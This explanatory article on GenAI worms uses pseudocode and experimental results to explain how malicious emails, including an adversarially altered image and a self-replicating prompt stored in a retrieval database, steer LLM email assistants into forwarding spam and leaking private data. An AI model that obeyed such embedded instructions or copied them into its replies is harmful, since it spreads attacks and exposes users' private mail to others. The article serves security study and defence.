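# Application-flow steering by GenAI worms: how a malicious message redirects an email assistant or agent

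## How an email assistant turns a model's answer into an action

Application-flow steering is an attack on software that uses a large language model's output to decide what to do next. The attacker crafts a message that leads the model to produce output that makes the application take an action the attacker chose, such as forwarding an email or sending out a file. If that action sends the message to people whose assistants work the same way, the attack spreads from one assistant to the next. Researchers call this a GenAI (generative AI) worm. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one in a laboratory and, in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented it as the first of its kind.

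Suppose Anna sends Ben a harmless email saying that Thursday's seminar has moved to room 204, and adds "please let the others know". Ben uses an assistant that sorts his mail into spam, mail to answer and mail to forward. The application combines Anna's email with its own standing rules and a few of Ben's recent emails into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns the label "forward" and three addresses. Ordinary code then reads the label and forwards the email to those addresses.

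```
 1  when an email arrives:
 2      prompt = rules + email + recent_emails
 3      answer = model(prompt)
 4      if answer.label == "spam":
 5          move_to_spam(email)
 6      if answer.label == "reply":
 7          send(answer.body, to = email.sender)
 8      if answer.label == "forward":
 9          for person in answer.recipients:
10              send(email, to = person)
```

This is a simplified version of the email client that Cohen and colleagues wrote for their experiments. Their client asked the model five questions in one session, gave it eight recent emails to pick recipients from, and received the answer as JSON, a standard text format with named fields.

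Lines 4 to 10 are the handler, the ordinary code that reads the model's output and starts the matching action. The handler only compares strings, so "forward" starts the forwarding routine regardless of what caused the model to produce it.

### Control flow and data flow

Control flow is the order in which a program takes its steps, including the choices that decide which step comes next. Here it consists mainly of the three tests in lines 4, 6 and 8. Data flow is the path that values take through the program. Anna's text goes into the prompt in line 2, through the model in line 3, and perhaps into the body of a reply in line 7.

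A traditional mail filter keeps data and control flow mostly separate. The developer writes a test, such as whether the sender is on the blocklist, and the email only supplies the value to check. The tests in Ben's assistant look just as fixed, but they check the model's answer, which depends on everything in the prompt, including Anna's words. A stranger's email can therefore affect the assistant's control flow.

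Untrusted text, meaning text from anyone other than the user and the developer, can shape the content of an output, such as the reply in line 7. It can also affect the choice of action by changing which of the three branches runs. A manipulated reply may leak something from Ben's recent mail, but only to the person who wrote to him, because line 7 fixes the address, whereas a manipulated label can send the message to people the sender has never heard of.

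The recipients in line 9 are hard to classify because they are data but also determine where the message goes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) counts recipients and message bodies as parameters of an action, separate from the choice and sequence of actions. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. If the assistant fixes its two steps (read the calendar, write the email) before it opens the calendar, a hostile calendar entry cannot add a third step. The entry can still change the body of the email, because fixing the steps protects the control flow but not the data flow.

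### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Line 2 joins the developer's rules and a stranger's email into one piece of text. Chat models receive role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and developers add their own delimiters and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes all of these as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Role tags are part of the same text stream, and the model must be trained to respect them.

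How well does it learn? Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure it. Take a task s, some data d, and a probe x, a small extra question such as what one calls a group of crows. Run the model g once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and compare:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

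D measures how much two output distributions differ, and E averages over many triples of task, data and probe. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero. The practical tests count appearances of a telltale word. If a model is supposed to classify the sentiment of a text containing the crow question, and its output includes "murder", it has answered a question that it should only have processed.

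On this practical version, where 100% is perfect, GPT-4 scored 20.8% and seven smaller open models averaged 37.5%. A better-worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but it still answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored. Its score may also be inflated because GPT-4 helped generate the test set. Fine-tuning raised the seven open models' average to 95.5%, but it also cut the share of probes they answered when they should have, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

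Those models are old now, and newer ones resist crude attempts much better. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) hid a fake user command in a web page that an agent had to summarise. Most of the models they tested followed it in 0 to 2% of attempts, though one small open model did so in 26%. Ye and colleagues think the models have mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to keep track of where text comes from. To test this, they trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside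 user tags.

The text's style influenced the model more than its label did. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but it matters for email because an attacker who can't change the tags may be able to get the same effect through a message's wording.

### Indirect prompt injection

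Until early 2023, most discussion of prompt injection, which means overriding an application's instructions with one's own text, assumed that the attacker typed into the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker need not be the user. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. For some of these routes, the attacker has to plant the text and wait for a search to retrieve it. Email involves very little waiting, because anyone who knows Ben's address can put text into line 2.

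An email assistant can act on a request inside a message even when no attacker is involved. Zverev and colleagues simulated an email client, told the model never to act on requests found inside emails, and asked it to summarise some messages. One came from a colleague planning a team event, who asked for a quick email confirming receipt. The model called the function that sends email and confirmed, although the request was meant for the human recipient.

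Anna's "please let the others know" is the same sort of sentence. In her case the assistant is supposed to take account of it.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds, and where it fails

Security engineers often compare this kind of attack to SQL injection, as do Cohen and colleagues. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. The comparison holds as far as the cause is concerned, because in both attacks a program pastes untrusted text into a channel that also carries commands, and something that should have been data gets executed.

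Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. SQL has a formal grammar, so a database can work out the structure of a command first and then insert the visitor's input as a value. This is called a parameterised query, and nothing in the inserted input can become a command. English has no such grammar, so no parser can mark where information stops and instruction begins in Anna's email. The same words can be either, depending on who is reading them and for what purpose. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model only ever predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no inherent category of data or of instruction. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix that may never come. He prefers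 to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can manipulate into using its privileges.

Zverev and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. Databases gained parameterised queries and processors gained non-executable memory, so a change of architecture might also let models separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture in which, from the input layer onwards, the model represents instructions and data differently. It reports better separation scores even without special safety training. These scores still fall short of the guarantee a parameterised query gives, which holds for every possible input.

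The handler that receives the model's answer accepts three labels and can reject anything else. This check stops garbled output but not steering, because "forward" is a valid label even when an email led the model to choose it wrongly.

### From a fixed menu to an agent

Ben's assistant picks one of three actions for each email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare a model in this role to a "switch" statement, the programming construct that picks one branch from a fixed list. In the safe version they recommend, the model chooses based on the user's request and never processes outside data. Ben's assistant chooses based on the incoming email, so the sender of a malicious email can influence which action it takes, although having only three actions limits the damage.

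An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out steps through tools, with little or no human approval. The developer gives the model a list of tools with their names and arguments. The model's output can then take the form of a tool call, which the application executes as an operation, such as sending an email or reading a file. Greshake and colleagues trace the technique to two earlier systems: Toolformer, which trained a model to work out which interface to call, when, and with what arguments, and ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions and fed the observed results back in. The core of an agent is a loop:

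```
context = user_request
repeat:
    step = model(context)
    if step is a final answer: stop
    result = run(step.tool, step.arguments)
    context = context + result
```

The last line matters most for security. If the tool was "read inbox", the result contains emails from strangers, which stay in the model's input when it chooses every later step. One message can therefore affect which tools run, in what order and with what arguments, whereas in the sorter it could affect only one choice among three. The developer didn't write the sequence in advance, so there is no fixed list of branches to inspect. David C's rule of thumb for estimating the possible damage is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the system can call.

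### Worms and zero-click attacks

A computer worm is malware that copies itself to new machines. It usually carries a payload, which is the harmful act it performs besides spreading. The Morris worm of 1988 had no payload, but it disrupted a good part of the early Internet just by copying itself. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues warned that prompts could act as worms, and singled out email clients that both read and send mail. A year later, Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II.

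Spread, replication and payload all have a place in the ten lines. Spread is the act of sending, in line 7 or line 10. Replication works differently in the two branches. Line 10 forwards the original email, so the handler does the copying and the model only has to produce the right label. One version of Morris II used a doctored image carrying an advertisement to produce that label. Line 7 sends text that the model wrote, so the attack spreads only if the model repeats it in the reply. An injected instruction that also causes the application to include it in its output is called an adversarial self-replicating prompt. The payload may be the advertisement or private details that the model copies from `recent_emails`. Some assistants search a larger store of old mail for relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation), which gives the model more to copy and can also hold the hostile text.

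Cohen and colleagues describe Morris II as zero-click, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click or do anything else. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread only when people opened an attachment, but Ben doesn't have to open anything because line 1 runs when mail arrives. Whether the attack is zero-click therefore depends on the application as well as the message. The application has to process the message automatically and act on the result without asking Ben. If it processes mail only when he asks for a summary, the attack can't start until he does, and if it asks for his approval before line 10, he has a chance to stop it.

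### Pipeline integrity

Pipeline integrity means that an agent's actions follow from what its user and developer authorised, not from untrusted content. One way to make this precise is to label data by whether it can be trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) carries such labels through the whole agent loop. It treats a model's answer as untrusted if any part of the prompt was, because nobody can trace which part of a prompt shaped which part of an answer. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle to summaries, so a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted, and to branches, so any step that runs because of an untrusted value inherits that value's restrictions.

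By that standard, Ben's assistant lacks integrity even when no email is malicious. The email is untrusted, so the answer, the label and every action in lines 5, 7 and 10 are untrusted too. But Ben wanted his mail sorted by its contents, so a sorter that ignored them would be useless to him.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, leave room for this. They require that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, but they let the user delegate: someone who tells an agent to follow a recipe has authorised the steps in the recipe. They add a separate condition for decisions that have to depend on outside content. If q is the user's request, d the untrusted data and J the decision, then

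J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every change δ that makes no difference to the correct answer. (Two further conditions cover where sensitive data may travel and whether the tools do only what they claim.) An advertisement remains an advertisement whatever someone does to the pixels of its picture, so a label that flips from "spam" to "forward" breaks the condition, even though Ben had authorised the assistant to forward mail. The formula does presuppose a correct answer. For Anna's note there may not be one until Ben has told the assistant whether requests like hers are enough to send mail in his name.

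## The 2024 experiment in which an image made an assistant forward spam

The first version of *Here Comes The AI Worm*, from March 2024, describes a worm that can spread in two ways. Malicious text can be saved in an assistant's store of old mail and copied into later replies, or a doctored image can make a sorter like Ben's forward the email it came with. Cohen and colleagues called the second method application-flow steering, which gave this class of attack its name. They thought the danger went beyond worms, because an outsider who can choose an application's next action can do harm even if nothing spreads.

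### What the attacker has to know

In the paper's threat model, the attacker is "patient zero", who sends one email and then has nothing more to do. Before sending it, the attacker has to find out which model output makes the application send mail. Cohen and colleagues suggest taking the application apart and looking for the handler, since its comparisons contain the exact words it responds to. In Ben's sorter, line 8 shows this output. Many applications that work like this are on GitHub, where anyone can read the code.

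The attacker then needs an input that makes the model produce those words. Cohen and colleagues assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate how a change in the input changes the output. They expect readers to find this assumption too strong, and defend it by arguing that few models are in use and many are free to download. Companies have published some of their own models, and others have leaked, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. An attacker who can't get a copy of the target model could prepare the message on a different one and hope that it also works on the target.

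That last option matters most for assistants that run on closed commercial models, and the experiment doesn't test it. Cohen and colleagues prepared the picture on the same model they then attacked, so their result applies to assistants built on a model the attacker can obtain.

The attacker also needs some idea of how the application words its request to the model, although the paper doesn't list this as a requirement. Cohen and colleagues prepared the picture for one email text and one request to classify it. That request differs slightly from the one used by the client they attacked, so the match probably doesn't have to be exact. They didn't measure how far the two could differ before the attack failed.

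### The test assistant

To avoid releasing a worm, Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email client in Python instead of attacking a real product. They supplied it with real messages from one author's academic account. The client sent its questions to LLaVA-7B, an open model that accepts both images and text and combines an image encoder with a language model called Vicuna. The researchers ran the model on their own server at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its answers vary little between runs.

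The client's five requests for each new email were:

1. Classify the email as "forward" if it is relevant to other people, "spam" if it is promotional, or "reply" if it needs a response, and answer in JSON.
2. Return the JSON object.
3. Read eight recent emails and say ok.
4. Choose the addresses of people who might be interested in the new email.
5. Add those addresses to the JSON object.

The model chooses the label before it sees any of the user's older mail, so the label depends only on the new email, its picture and the client's wording. The older mail affects only the choice of recipients. If none of Ben's contacts has ever shown an interest in shopping offers, for example, the model can't take that into account when it decides whether to forward one.

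The handler has the same three branches as Ben's. If the label is "forward", it searches the model's answer for anything that looks like an email address and forwards the message to each one. The code printed in the paper doesn't check whether Ben knows the sender or the recipients, or whether his assistant has already forwarded the same message.

### One advertisement with two labels

For the demonstration, Cohen and colleagues used a genuine email from the drone maker DJI advertising its Cyber Monday sale. With the original picture attached, the model correctly classified the email as spam or promotional. The client would have moved it to the spam folder and not forwarded it.

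The researchers then altered the picture and left the text alone. They extended a method that Nassi had developed with Eugene Bagdasaryan and others in 2023. The method uses the model's internals to find many tiny pixel changes that together push the output towards a text chosen in advance. Here, that text was the JSON answer that makes the handler forward the email. With the altered picture attached, the model classified the same advertisement as "forward".

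The paper describes this as a prompt embedded in an image, but the picture contains no readable sentence. The altered pixels affect the model's output without stating a request, unlike the failures in the previous section, where models obeyed requests that they should only have processed. A model could learn to ignore every written command inside an email and still mislabel this one. The method builds on research into adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Researchers were already studying this weakness in 2014, before there were chat assistants.

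A single wrong label causes both the harm and the spread, because it keeps the payload, an advertisement, out of the spam folder and makes the assistant forward it to other people. The image does not steal any data; the theft of personal data reported in the press involved the paper's other worm, which spreads through stored email.

*LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier, 2024) quotes Nassi as saying that any kind of image containing spam, abuse material or propaganda could be forwarded this way. Schneier called the attack a natural extension of prompt injection, but thought it was neat to see it working.

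### How much text a picture can produce

Cohen and colleagues tested the image method separately from the email client. They took ten pictures of worms from Wikipedia, including an earthworm and a hookworm, and tried to make LLaVA output the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens of Wikipedia's article on computer worms. With ten pictures and seven lengths, they ran 70 tests.

Each altered picture's success rate was the share of ten runs in which the model's output matched the target exactly. The rate fell as the target grew longer.

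This limits flow steering less than it limits a worm that spreads as text. Such a worm requires the model to repeat a whole paragraph of instructions, whereas flow steering only requires the word "forward" to appear in the right field for the handler. The target in the email demonstration also included a subject line and a short opening for the body, but was still much shorter than a paragraph.

The researchers also measured how much the pictures had changed. On average, more than 90% of the pixels were different from the original, but Cohen and colleagues call the change negligible because the average distance between the original and the altered picture was below 0.000085. They calculated this distance as

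d = ‖x′ − x‖₂ / N

where x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one and N is the number of pixels. The double bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Dividing by N makes the score smaller than the change to a typical pixel. If every pixel changes by the same amount c, the straight-line distance is c√N, so the score is c/√N. For a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a score of 0.000085 corresponds to a change of about 0.019 per pixel, or roughly five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Most people would struggle to see that change, but it is more than 200 times the published score.

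The paper includes example pictures from before and after the prompt was added to support its claim that the hidden prompt is invisible. It also asserts that neither a person nor an automated check could detect the prompt, but it reports no tests with viewers or detection software.

The 70 tests used unrelated text, so they show what the image method can do but not how reliably the attack works on the email assistant. The paper's only evidence for the attack on the assistant is one advertisement and one altered picture, with the label before and after. It gives no figure for how often the altered picture produced "forward".

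### Who received the advertisement

The attacker chose the action and left the model to select recipients from the user's recent mail. Cohen and colleagues say this makes the worm autonomous, since the attacker doesn't need a list of addresses. To find out what influenced the selection, they put the eight emails in a random order and then rotated them so that each email appeared once in every position. They ran the model ten times on each of the eight orders, for a total of 80 runs.

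The model selected contacts in the first three positions less than 34% of the time and those in the last five more than 50% of the time. The last five positions therefore supplied more than 2.5 recipients per run on average.

Every email appeared in every position, so the difference can't be due to some contacts being more interested in drones than others. The paper doesn't explain it, but the wording of the client's fourth request might. The request tells the model to choose based on "the five emails", although the client has just supplied eight, and the five positions with the higher rates are the last five. The model may have taken the number literally and focused on the last five it read.

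The length of the emails may also have played a part. LLaVA could accept only 2,048 tokens, so the researchers cut each of the eight emails to its first 256 tokens. Eight emails of that length would fill the entire limit. If most of the emails were that long, there was no room left for the advertisement, the picture and the client's questions, and some of the input must have been lost. The paper doesn't report whether this happened. The position effect fairly describes how this client behaved, but it is weak evidence about how other assistants would choose.

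A second set of 80 runs tested whether an attacker could do better by imitating mail that the recipients already had, since the model might favor the sender of a matching email as a recipient. Cohen and colleagues imagined a student at Cornell Tech who copies the content of an email that the school has sent to everyone. To simulate this, they replaced one of the eight older emails, chosen at random, with the DJI advertisement. The model selected the sender of the matching email no more often than it selected the other seven senders on average.

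Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that the worm will keep moving to new hosts instead of returning to the person it came from. The result doesn't support so strong a claim, because a previous sender who is no more likely than anyone else to be chosen can still be chosen. Some copies would go back to people who had already received the advertisement. The printed handler keeps no record of what it has forwarded, so their assistants could send it out again, which would add to the traffic without reaching anyone new.

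### Whether the picture copies itself

The paper defines an adversarial self-replicating prompt formally. If G is the model and x is the input, the simplest form is

G(x) = x

The model's output is the same as its input. The paper writes this with an arrow, and adds a form for a prompt that sits inside a longer text and also does harm:

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

Here ‖ joins pieces of text, and w and y are any text surrounding the prompt. The model outputs the payload followed by the prompt, so the next model that reads the output also receives the prompt. Cohen and colleagues compare an ordinary prompt to code that produces data, and a self-replicating prompt to code that produces more code.

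The researchers place the picture under the simpler form, G(x) = x, but it is hard to find an x that makes the equation true. LLaVA takes in pictures and text but produces only text. If x is the email with its picture, the output is a short JSON object that looks nothing like the email. If x is only the text that the researchers encoded in the picture, the model does output x, but the next assistant needs to receive the altered picture for the attack to work, and the model doesn't produce it.

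The application has to copy the picture, as line 10 does in Ben's assistant. The printed handler passes the model's answer and an address to a function named `forward`. The paper doesn't include that function's code, but the attack can spread only if the function attaches the original picture. If it sent only text, the model's output would be the same, but the attack would end with Ben.

The picture can still count as a worm, at least in design, because the arrival of one message causes more copies to go out without the attacker's help. It doesn't matter much which component makes the copies. But the picture lacks a prompt that the model itself replicates.

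The distinction affects which defences could work. For self-replicating prompts, Cohen and colleagues propose rephrasing the model's output so that it no longer contains pieces of the input. In a later version of the paper, they tested a filter that looks for input text repeated in the output. Neither defence suits the image, because the output is a standard answer that an honest email could also produce. Rephrasing would either leave the label intact or break the handler, which expects an exact word.

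### Spread without a measured chain

Cohen and colleagues saw "no need to evaluate the propagation rate" for the image. They reasoned that spread is certain because the handler forwards the message whenever the model outputs "forward". This holds for the first step, but a worm also has to work on the assistants that receive the copies, and several things could go wrong there.

The forwarded email has a new subject line and a line announcing a forwarded message, whereas the researchers had prepared the picture to work with the advertisement's original text. The altered picture may still produce "forward" with the changed text, but the paper doesn't report a test. A mail program might also shrink or compress the picture on the way, changing the pixels that the attack depends on. For the email to spread further, the recipients would have to use an assistant with a similar handler and a model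 on which the picture works. If Anna's assistant runs on a different model, the paper offers only an untested hope that such pictures transfer.

Cohen and colleagues later simulated the text-based worm spreading over 20 hops, from one employee's mail to the next. A similar test of the image was feasible but never done, so its ability to spread over several steps is an inference from the code.

The first version is also inconsistent about how the picture spreads. Its overview calls the spread "active", because infection triggers the next round of sending at once, but its list of the attack's characteristics calls it "passive". The second label seems to mean that the user doesn't have to click on anything. The same heading appears in the account of the stored-email worm, which does have to wait until a later message causes the assistant to retrieve it. The picture's spread is active by the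 paper's definition. This matters for containing an outbreak, because the only delay between one host and the next is the time it takes to deliver and process an email.

### Who should fix it

Cohen and colleagues blame Morris II on the way developers build applications around the models, not on a bug in the AI services. They want developers to assess the risk of worms when designing systems that exchange messages. Before publishing the paper, they nevertheless sent it to OpenAI and Google through the companies' bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws.

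On 30 January 2024, Google replied that the findings were intended behaviour. After further emails, the company's AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in its own systems, asked for a meeting to discuss the impact on Gemini and ways of reducing it. Google's reply concerned the paper as a whole, but Cohen and colleagues had tested Gemini only with the text worm. They had used the picture only against LLaVA, which isn't a Google model, so the reply gives little indication of what Google thought about the picture.

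Collins reports in *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* that an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired the researchers seemed to have exploited prompt-injection-type weaknesses by relying on user input that nobody had checked or filtered. This explanation also makes the application's developer responsible. But it is hard to say what a filter should have looked for in the DJI email, because the text was a genuine advertisement and the picture looked like the one the company had sent.

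A more robust model would have recognised the obvious advertisement as spam and prevented this particular attack. But spam filters make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, and a mistake usually just leaves one unwanted email in an inbox. Here the mistake could spread the email to other people because the developer had also used the model's label to decide whether to forward mail. The paper's diagnosis on this point seems right, although the researchers tested only a vulnerable application they had written themselves.

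Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* quotes Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the software company Synopsys, who proposed splitting AI applications into separate services with checks between them. An operator could then ask why an email agent was sending out images, and restrict it. Such a check could stop the assistant from forwarding attachments from strangers without having to recognise the image's altered pixels.

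Cohen and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual traffic patterns between assistants and mail servers, as older defences against worms do. They acknowledge that requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends an email could stop the spread, but they consider it bad practice to rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses. The picture makes approval easier in one respect, because Ben could see that his assistant was about to send a drone advertisement to his colleagues even though the altered pixels were invisible to him.

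### What became of the experiment

In the January 2025 version, Cohen and colleagues dropped the image attack without giving a reason and kept only the worm that spreads through stored email. In the conclusion, they propose testing Morris II with non-textual inputs as future work, without mentioning that the first version had already used one. The version in the proceedings of the 2025 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security has a new subtitle and calls the worm RAGworm. Its abstract also covers only spread through stored email. The evidence for the image attack therefore comes only from the first version.

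The same researchers returned to steering an application's flow, this time without the image, in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (2024). In that paper, the attacker's input is a command to override the model's safeguards, followed by commands to produce the output needed to steer the application.

LLaVA-7B, long since superseded, was a small research model with room for only a few pages of text. Its results are weak evidence of how often a current model would give the wrong label. OpenAI's 2026 tests are more direct evidence, at least for injections that copy themselves. The test assistant's design is less dated, because a handler that acts on any valid label will also act on a wrong one from a newer model.

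At the end of the first version, Cohen and colleagues said they expected worms of this kind to appear in real products and cause significant harm within a few years, "maybe even in the next two-three years". Counting from March 2024, that period runs until early 2027. They contrasted their warning with a 1996 paper by Adam Young and Moti Yung that described ransomware long before criminals had the means to make it widespread. They argued that the infrastructure and knowledge needed for GenAI worms already existed, that companies were rapidly connecting AI models to their products, and that attacks only ever improve. They hoped that publishing the warning would help prove it wrong.

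Researchers have since built other worms. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, lists three cases under AI worms. One of them, AgentHopper, is a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through git repositories, which programmers use to store and share code. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model as a tool for attacking other machines, rather than as the victim. The worm examines each machine it reaches and works out a new way to break in. Its creators ran it only inside a contained virtual network. Both worms make Cohen and colleagues' forecast more plausible, but neither fulfils it, because they predicted harm to people using real products.

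## The retrieval-based worm: steering what the assistant reads and writes

The other worm in Cohen and colleagues' paper is a text message that sits in an assistant's store of old mail until the model copies it, together with private information, into a reply to someone else. Unlike the altered image, it doesn't change which action the assistant chooses. The researchers later tested it on more models and more mail, so the evidence for it is much better than for the image.

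### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model has no built-in information about Ben's mailbox, and the whole mailbox would rarely fit into a prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) therefore searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input.

The search works with numbers instead of words. An embedding model converts each stored email into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and gives similar vectors to texts about similar things. When a new email arrives, the application converts that too and compares it with every vector in the store. A common measure is cosine similarity:

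cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The application adds the k emails with the highest scores to the prompt, and k is called the context size. A simplified assistant that answers mail this way looks like this:

```
1  when an email arrives:
2      context = the k stored emails most similar to email
3      reply = model(rules + context + email)
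4      send(reply, to = email.sender)
5      add email and reply to the store
```

The search in line 2 ranks emails by subject matter and ignores who wrote them. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) points out that any document in a mailbox may enter the model's context unless the developer carefully limits the search.

### How a stored message spreads

Suppose that Ben and Anna both use this assistant. The attack then runs as follows:

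1. The attacker emails Ben. His assistant answers and stores the exchange, including the instructions in the attacker's email.
2. Days later, Anna emails Ben about something else. The assistant searches the store, and the attacker's email is among the k best matches.
3. The model reads the stored instructions while it is answering Anna. It writes a normal answer, then adds a copy of the instructions and some private details from the other emails in its context.
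4. The assistant sends all of this to Anna, and her assistant stores it.
5. When Carla writes to Anna, the same thing can happen again.

This is still indirect prompt injection, but the hostile text reaches the model through the search rather than the message it is answering. Anna's email is harmless, so a filter that checked only new mail at reply time would find nothing. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that retrieved documents can make an unsafe answer look well supported.

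Cohen and colleagues build this self-replicating prompt from three parts: an attempt to override the application's rules, an instruction to copy the text, and a harmful task. The model's output repeats all three and adds the payload, such as a list of phone numbers. The payload and the harmless text around the prompt can differ in every email. The model makes the copy, a step the application performed in the image attack.

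This attack requires less knowledge than the image-based one. Cohen and colleagues assume an attacker who can send the victim an email but knows nothing about the model, the embedding method or the contents of the victim's store. They consider the override the only difficult part to write, and note that people share overrides openly on the internet.

### The actions stay as designed

None of the five lines tests the model's answer, so the assistant searches, writes, sends and stores in that order whether or not the store holds a malicious email. It would have replied to Anna without the attack. The attacker controls part of what the model reads in line 3 and part of what it writes. In the image attack, by contrast, the attacker changed what the assistant did with the email, and the assistant passed on its text and picture unchanged.

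The application still sets the destination, so Ben's private details go to Anna, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues say the purpose of such a leak is to embarrass people in front of those they write to. The attacker could also use the worm to spread propaganda or phishing links. An attacker who wanted the data could presumably write to Ben again and receive a contaminated reply. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* warns that a hostile sender can extract information from an inbox even if the user approves every draft.

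Fixing an agent's steps in advance stops an outsider from adding a new one, as in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' calendar example. It doesn't help against this worm, because the assistant's steps are already fixed and the worm uses them in their normal order.

The worm also depends on how much the assistant does without the user. In the first version of the paper, the assistant sends its replies automatically. In the revised version, it drafts a reply, drafts a new email from a subject line, or expands the user's short text, and the user sends the result. A user who reads the draft would see a block of strange instructions and a list of private details. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that attackers could use special characters to make the instructions invisible but that the payload would still show. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*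 (2026) points out that a zero-click attack of this kind also needs an application that indexes and retrieves the message automatically.

### The first results, from 2024

For the first version, Cohen and colleagues used 50 emails from one author's academic account, 25 received and 25 sent. They used each received email in turn as the new message and put the other 49 in the store with the malicious email. They asked Gemini Pro and GPT-4 for a reply, with context sizes from 5 to 50 emails.

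A copy counted as successful only if it reproduced the instructions word for word, which probably understates the danger, since a slightly altered copy might also work. The test for the leak was lenient, because one private item in the reply was enough.

In the table below, the "random email" column is a calculation from the size of the store and doesn't come from the paper.

| Model | Emails in context | Malicious email retrieved | Random email retrieved | Instructions copied and data leaked | Reported spread |
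|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 5–15 | 5–10% | 10–30% | 100% | 1 in 10–20 emails |
| Gemini Pro | 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–60% | 40–80% | 1 in 2–5 |
| Gemini Pro | 35–50 | 65–100% | 70–100% | 0–30% | 1 in 10 |
| GPT-4 | 5–10 | 5–10% | 10–20% | 100% | 1 in 10–20 |
| GPT-4 | 15–50 | 10–100% | 30–100% | 30–50% | 1 in 2–5 |
| GPT-4 | 35–50 | 65–100% | 70–100% | 0–30% | 1 in 5–20 |

The last two rows give different rates for overlapping context sizes, so at least one range must be wrong. A larger context made both models more likely to receive the malicious email but less likely to follow its instructions, so the worm worked best at intermediate context sizes.

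The retrieval figures give no sign that the malicious email reached the model more often than a random email would have. With 50 emails in the store and room for 50 in the context, the search returns all of them, and the ranges at smaller sizes show no clear advantage either. The experiment shows that these two models would follow the malicious email's instructions once it is in their context, but it provides little evidence of how often the search would retrieve that email from a mailbox with thousands of messages.

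### The Enron study

The January 2025 revision used emails from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Cohen and colleagues picked 20 employees at random and gave each a store of 100 emails, 50 received and 50 sent, plus the malicious one. The main model was Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The researchers first varied the harmless opening of the malicious email. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the stored emails as context, the malicious email was included 77.1% of the time if it opened with a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with a friendly note of congratulation. An attacker can therefore target an organisation by writing about it. A random email would be retrieved about 70% of the time, so the Wikipedia opening did slightly better than chance and the congratulations did much worse.

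The choice of embedding model mattered about as much. With a context of 60% of the store, the same malicious email had a retrieval rate of 57.1% with Google's embedding model, 34.7% and 34.0% with the medium and large versions of the GTE model, and 19.9% with the small version. The attacker can't choose the embedding model and may not know which one the victim's assistant uses.

The researchers then ran 1,000 trials for each of the three ways of writing an email. A trial succeeded if the search found the malicious email, the model copied the instructions, and the reply leaked something. With 20 emails in the context, the worm succeeded about 20% of the time when the model wrote a reply or expanded a draft. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line alone, because the subject lines didn't mention Enron. The paper's most quoted result, that the worm compromises one new assistant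 for every five emails the model generates, comes from the 20% rate.

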